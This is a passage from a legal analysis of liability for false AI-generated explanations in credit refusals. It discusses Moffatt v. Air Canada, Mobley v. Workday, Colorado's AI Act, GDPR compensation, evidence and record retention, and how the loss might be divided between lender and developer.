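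Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had no reason to suspect that one part of the site contradicted another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

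The loan applicant's case is similar because the lender put the false figure in its own letter and could have tested it for about $2.75, while the applicant had no means of checking it. Collazo (2021) points out in *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* that Congress also meant these notices to educate applicants. A lender can therefore hardly claim that only a foolish applicant would take them seriously.

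But *Moffatt* is a small-claims decision from British Columbia, and US courts don't have to follow it. A US lender would have at least four arguments:

- **It owed no duty of care.** Many state courts are reluctant to find that a lender owes one to an applicant it has refused.
- **It made no promise about the future.** The letter describes what the lender would have done on the original application. That helps if the figure was true at the time and the model later changed, but not if the figure was false from the start.
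- **The applicant relied on it unreasonably.** This is more convincing if the letter explained that the figure didn't guarantee approval.
- **Federal law bars the claim.** Section 1681h(e) of the Fair Credit Reporting Act restricts negligence claims over information that a lender gives someone after refusing them because of a credit report, unless it acted with malice or intent to injure. The applicant could answer that this protects what the lender reports about them, not a false statement about its own model.

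The applicant would therefore have a reasonable case on the facts but an uncertain one in law, and the claim would probably be worth too little to interest a lawyer.

### Suing the vendor: Mobley v. Workday

The lender may have rented the model or bought a complete decision system from a vendor. A central question in *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case about hiring software, is whether a rejected applicant can sue the vendor.

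Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening platform and was rejected for all of them. He sued Workday in 2023 but none of the employers. According to the law firm Seyfarth, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency in July 2024 but let Mobley argue that it was the employers' agent. Federal employment discrimination law defines "employer" to include an employer's agents. Lin reasoned that the software allegedly took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than simply applying the employers' criteria.

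Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that a vendor can be an employer's agent even when the employer can't see how the vendor's software works. An agent normally acts under someone else's control, and for Chang the test is whether the employer has the right to control, even if it rarely uses that right. An employer can switch features off, audit the results, overrule a recommendation or cancel the contract. Chang would exclude vendors that only supply a tool, such as a database with no scoring.

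Mobley's case has grown but remains unresolved. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join a nationwide age discrimination claim. In June 2026, she refused to dismiss most of the newer claims, including one under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday denies the allegations and says its tools don't make hiring decisions.

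On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court not to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of wider classes of applicants, and to break up the age claim, which would leave the more than 15,000 people who have joined it to sue individually. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the disputed decisions. Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026) gives the hearing date as March 9, 2027. The court hasn't decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

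Even if Mobley wins, the loan applicant couldn't simply copy the argument, because the case is about discrimination in hiring, not false explanations. But the applicant might have a similar argument under credit law, since Regulation B's broad definition of a creditor could cover a vendor whose model approves and refuses applications for a lender. The vendor would reply that it sells software and the lender decides. It could add that under Regulation B, one creditor isn't responsible for another's violation unless it knew of the practice, or had reasonable notice of it, before becoming involved in the transaction. A vendor that advertised untested explanations for use in notices would find it hard to claim ignorance.

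### What the lender can recover from the developer

If the applicant wins, the lender may try to recover the cost from the model's developer. Whether it can depends mostly on their contract. Developers' standard terms commonly state that outputs may be wrong, make customers responsible for checking them, and cap liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. If a lender had paid $40,000 in fees that year and then lost a class action with $500,000 in punitive damages, such a cap would leave it with at least $460,000 to pay. A lender with more bargaining power could negotiate an indemnity, a promise by the developer to cover certain losses.

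The applicant has no contract with the developer, and US courts often reject negligence and product liability claims for purely financial losses. A developer of a general-purpose model may not know that the lender uses it for credit decisions.

Colorado's new Act changes this, but mainly for discrimination. In a case under the state's anti-discrimination laws, a court must divide fault between the deployer (here, the lender) and the developer. Suppose the model refused the applicant by using their address as a stand-in for race. If the damages are $100,000 and the court finds the lender 70% at fault and the developer 30%, their shares would be $70,000 and $30,000. The developer is liable only if the lender used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or contracted for.

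The Act also voids contract terms that shift a company's liability for its own part in such discrimination to the other company. In *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, Goodwin expects this to encourage both sides to test their systems and developers to define intended uses more clearly. Goodwin also concludes that the Act rules out joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the whole sum from either company. However, the Act creates no such liability "except to the extent permitted under existing law", so it may still apply where existing law allows it.

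None of these rules applies if the figure was merely false. The lender and developer can still allocate that loss by contract. The applicant can't sue under the Act itself, because only the attorney general can enforce its notice requirements. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be cured, the company has 60 days to cure it before facing a lawsuit, unless it violated the Act knowingly or repeatedly. This right to cure ends in 2030. The Act makes violations deceptive trade practices, which carry penalties of up to $20,000 each under Colorado's consumer protection law.

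A lender could perhaps cure one false letter by sending a corrected one, but this wouldn't compensate the applicant for the $270. The Act preserves claims under other laws, and using an automated system is no defence to them. Connecticut has had a similar rule for employers since October 1, 2026. Mills reports that it bars them from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

### Compensation and fines in Europe

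European applicants can claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR if a violation caused them financial or other harm. The CJEU has held that a violation alone isn't enough but that the harm doesn't have to be serious (*Österreichische Post*, 2023). If the applicant in Vienna asked for an explanation and received the false 60% figure in response, they could argue that the lender violated Article 15 and that the violation cost them money.

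The lender escapes liability only if it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the harm. A vendor that processed the data for the lender is liable only if it broke its own duties under the GDPR or ignored the lender's lawful instructions. If both are liable, the applicant can claim the full amount from either company, and whichever pays can recover the other's share.

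Data protection authorities can also fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violating people's rights to information. The UK has the same right to compensation, and its maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of turnover.

Two other European measures offer this applicant little. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have helped victims get evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, required courts to presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw it. The new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after December 9, 2026. But it compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, and its introduction says that purely financial loss and discrimination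 don't trigger liability by themselves. The applicant would have to rely on the GDPR or national law.

### Proving that the figure was false

Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and could compare it with a policy on a public web page. The loan applicant has two letters but can't compare them with the model's decision boundary, because it isn't public.

The second refusal doesn't prove that the first letter was wrong, because the model or the rest of the applicant's file might have changed since then. To find out, someone has to re-run the original application on the original model with utilisation at 60%, and the applicant can't do that.

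In a US civil case, the applicant has to show that the figure was probably false. Suppose that a third of the lender's unchecked figures are false, and that 95% of people who follow a false figure get refused again. Suppose also that 20% of people who follow a true one get refused, because their file or the model has changed. Given a second refusal, the probability that the figure was false is:

(⅓ × 0.95) / (⅓ × 0.95 + ⅔ × 0.20) ≈ 0.70

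If half of the people who followed a true figure were still refused, the probability that this applicant's figure was false would be only 49%, just short of what the applicant needs. The applicant wouldn't know these rates anyway, and a court may want evidence about the applicant's own letter rather than letters in general.

A lawsuit can produce that evidence through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant material. The applicant could ask for the prompt, the model's outputs, the version number and any tests, demand records from the developer, and ask the court to let an expert re-run the application. Both companies might object that this would be too expensive or would reveal trade secrets, though courts often protect secrets by limiting who may see them. But the applicant has to file a plausible claim before discovery starts, and many people never get that far. Claims Journal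 reports that lawsuits over AI hiring tools are still rare, and that experts say this is because of technical complexity and because applicants often don't know a company used AI.

By the time someone asks for the records, they may no longer exist:

| Rule | How long the company must keep records |
|---|---|
| Regulation B, consumer credit | 25 months after notifying the applicant |
| Regulation B, most business credit | 12 months after notifying the applicant |
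| Colorado's Act | at least 3 years |
| Earnest settlement | 4 years after acting on the application |

A US applicant has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but a lender generally has to keep the file for only 25 months, so it can lawfully delete the file almost three years before the deadline to sue. It must keep the records longer if it learns it is under investigation or facing a lawsuit.

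Regulation B requires lenders to keep the application, the information they used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons. The prompt and the model's output arguably count as information used in the evaluation, but the rule doesn't mention the model itself. The Earnest settlement more specifically requires Earnest to keep records of each application's inputs, the model's prediction and how Earnest used it, and an inventory of each model's parameters and the dates it was in use.

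A lender that rents a language model can't keep a copy of its parameters, so once the developer retires that version, nobody outside the developer can re-run the decision. Colorado's Act requires developers to tell deployers about material updates, but not to keep old versions running. The re-run therefore has to happen before then, and only the lender can be sure of doing it in time.

Missing records can hurt the lender too. It has the burden of proving that an error was inadvertent, and without a record of its tests it can't show that it had reasonable procedures.

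### Who should bear the loss

The case for making the lender pay is based on cost. US courts sometimes judge negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a third of unchecked figures are false, 10% of the people who receive a false one act on it, and each of them loses $270. The expected loss is ⅓ × 0.10 × $270 = $9 per letter, while testing the figure costs about $2.75. On these assumptions about error rate and loss, testing is worthwhile if more than about 3% of recipients would act on a false figure. The lender is also the only company that knows its prompt, has the applicant's file and chooses what to send.

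A developer may still deserve some of the blame. It sees its model's errors across many customers, whereas a small credit union may see only a few complaints and have nobody who can design a test. If a vendor advertises that its software writes accurate reasons, customers will reasonably check those reasons less. And if lenders always pay, developers have less incentive to train models that predict their own decisions well. These arguments are much weaker against the developer of a general-purpose model, because that developer made no such promise and can't know where each lender's prompt puts the decision boundary.

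Dividing the loss by fault, as Colorado does for discrimination, seems fair to the companies, but to recover $270 the applicant might have to prove what each company did wrong. The GDPR's approach to shared liability suits the applicant better, since one company pays in full and then recovers the other's share. For a false counterfactual, it would make sense for the applicant to claim the full loss from the lender. The lender could then recover from a vendor that had promised accurate reasons or withheld the information needed to check them.

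### Complaints and defences

| Complaint | Likely defendant | Legal basis | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The notice misstated or omitted a principal reason | lender | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | inadvertent error despite reasonable procedures |
| The notice gave the wrong key factors for a credit score | lender | Fair Credit Reporting Act, section 1681m | reasonable procedures; private suits mostly barred |
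| The false figure misled applicants | lender | federal and state laws on deception | the figure wasn't material, or the law exempts the lender |
| The applicant lost money by relying on the figure | lender | negligent misrepresentation | no duty of care, or unreasonable reliance |
| The model refused the applicant because of race | lender, possibly the developer | anti-discrimination law, with fault divided in Colorado | for the developer, that the lender used the system in an unintended way |
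| Hiring software screened people out unlawfully | vendor | federal employment law, as the employer's agent | the vendor supplied a tool and the employer decided |
| The Colorado notice was inadequate | deployer | Colorado's Act, enforced by the attorney general | cure within 60 days |
| The lender had to pay because the model was wrong | developer | contract | disclaimer of accuracy and cap on liability |
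| A European applicant received a false explanation | lender | GDPR, Article 82 | the explanation caused no harm |
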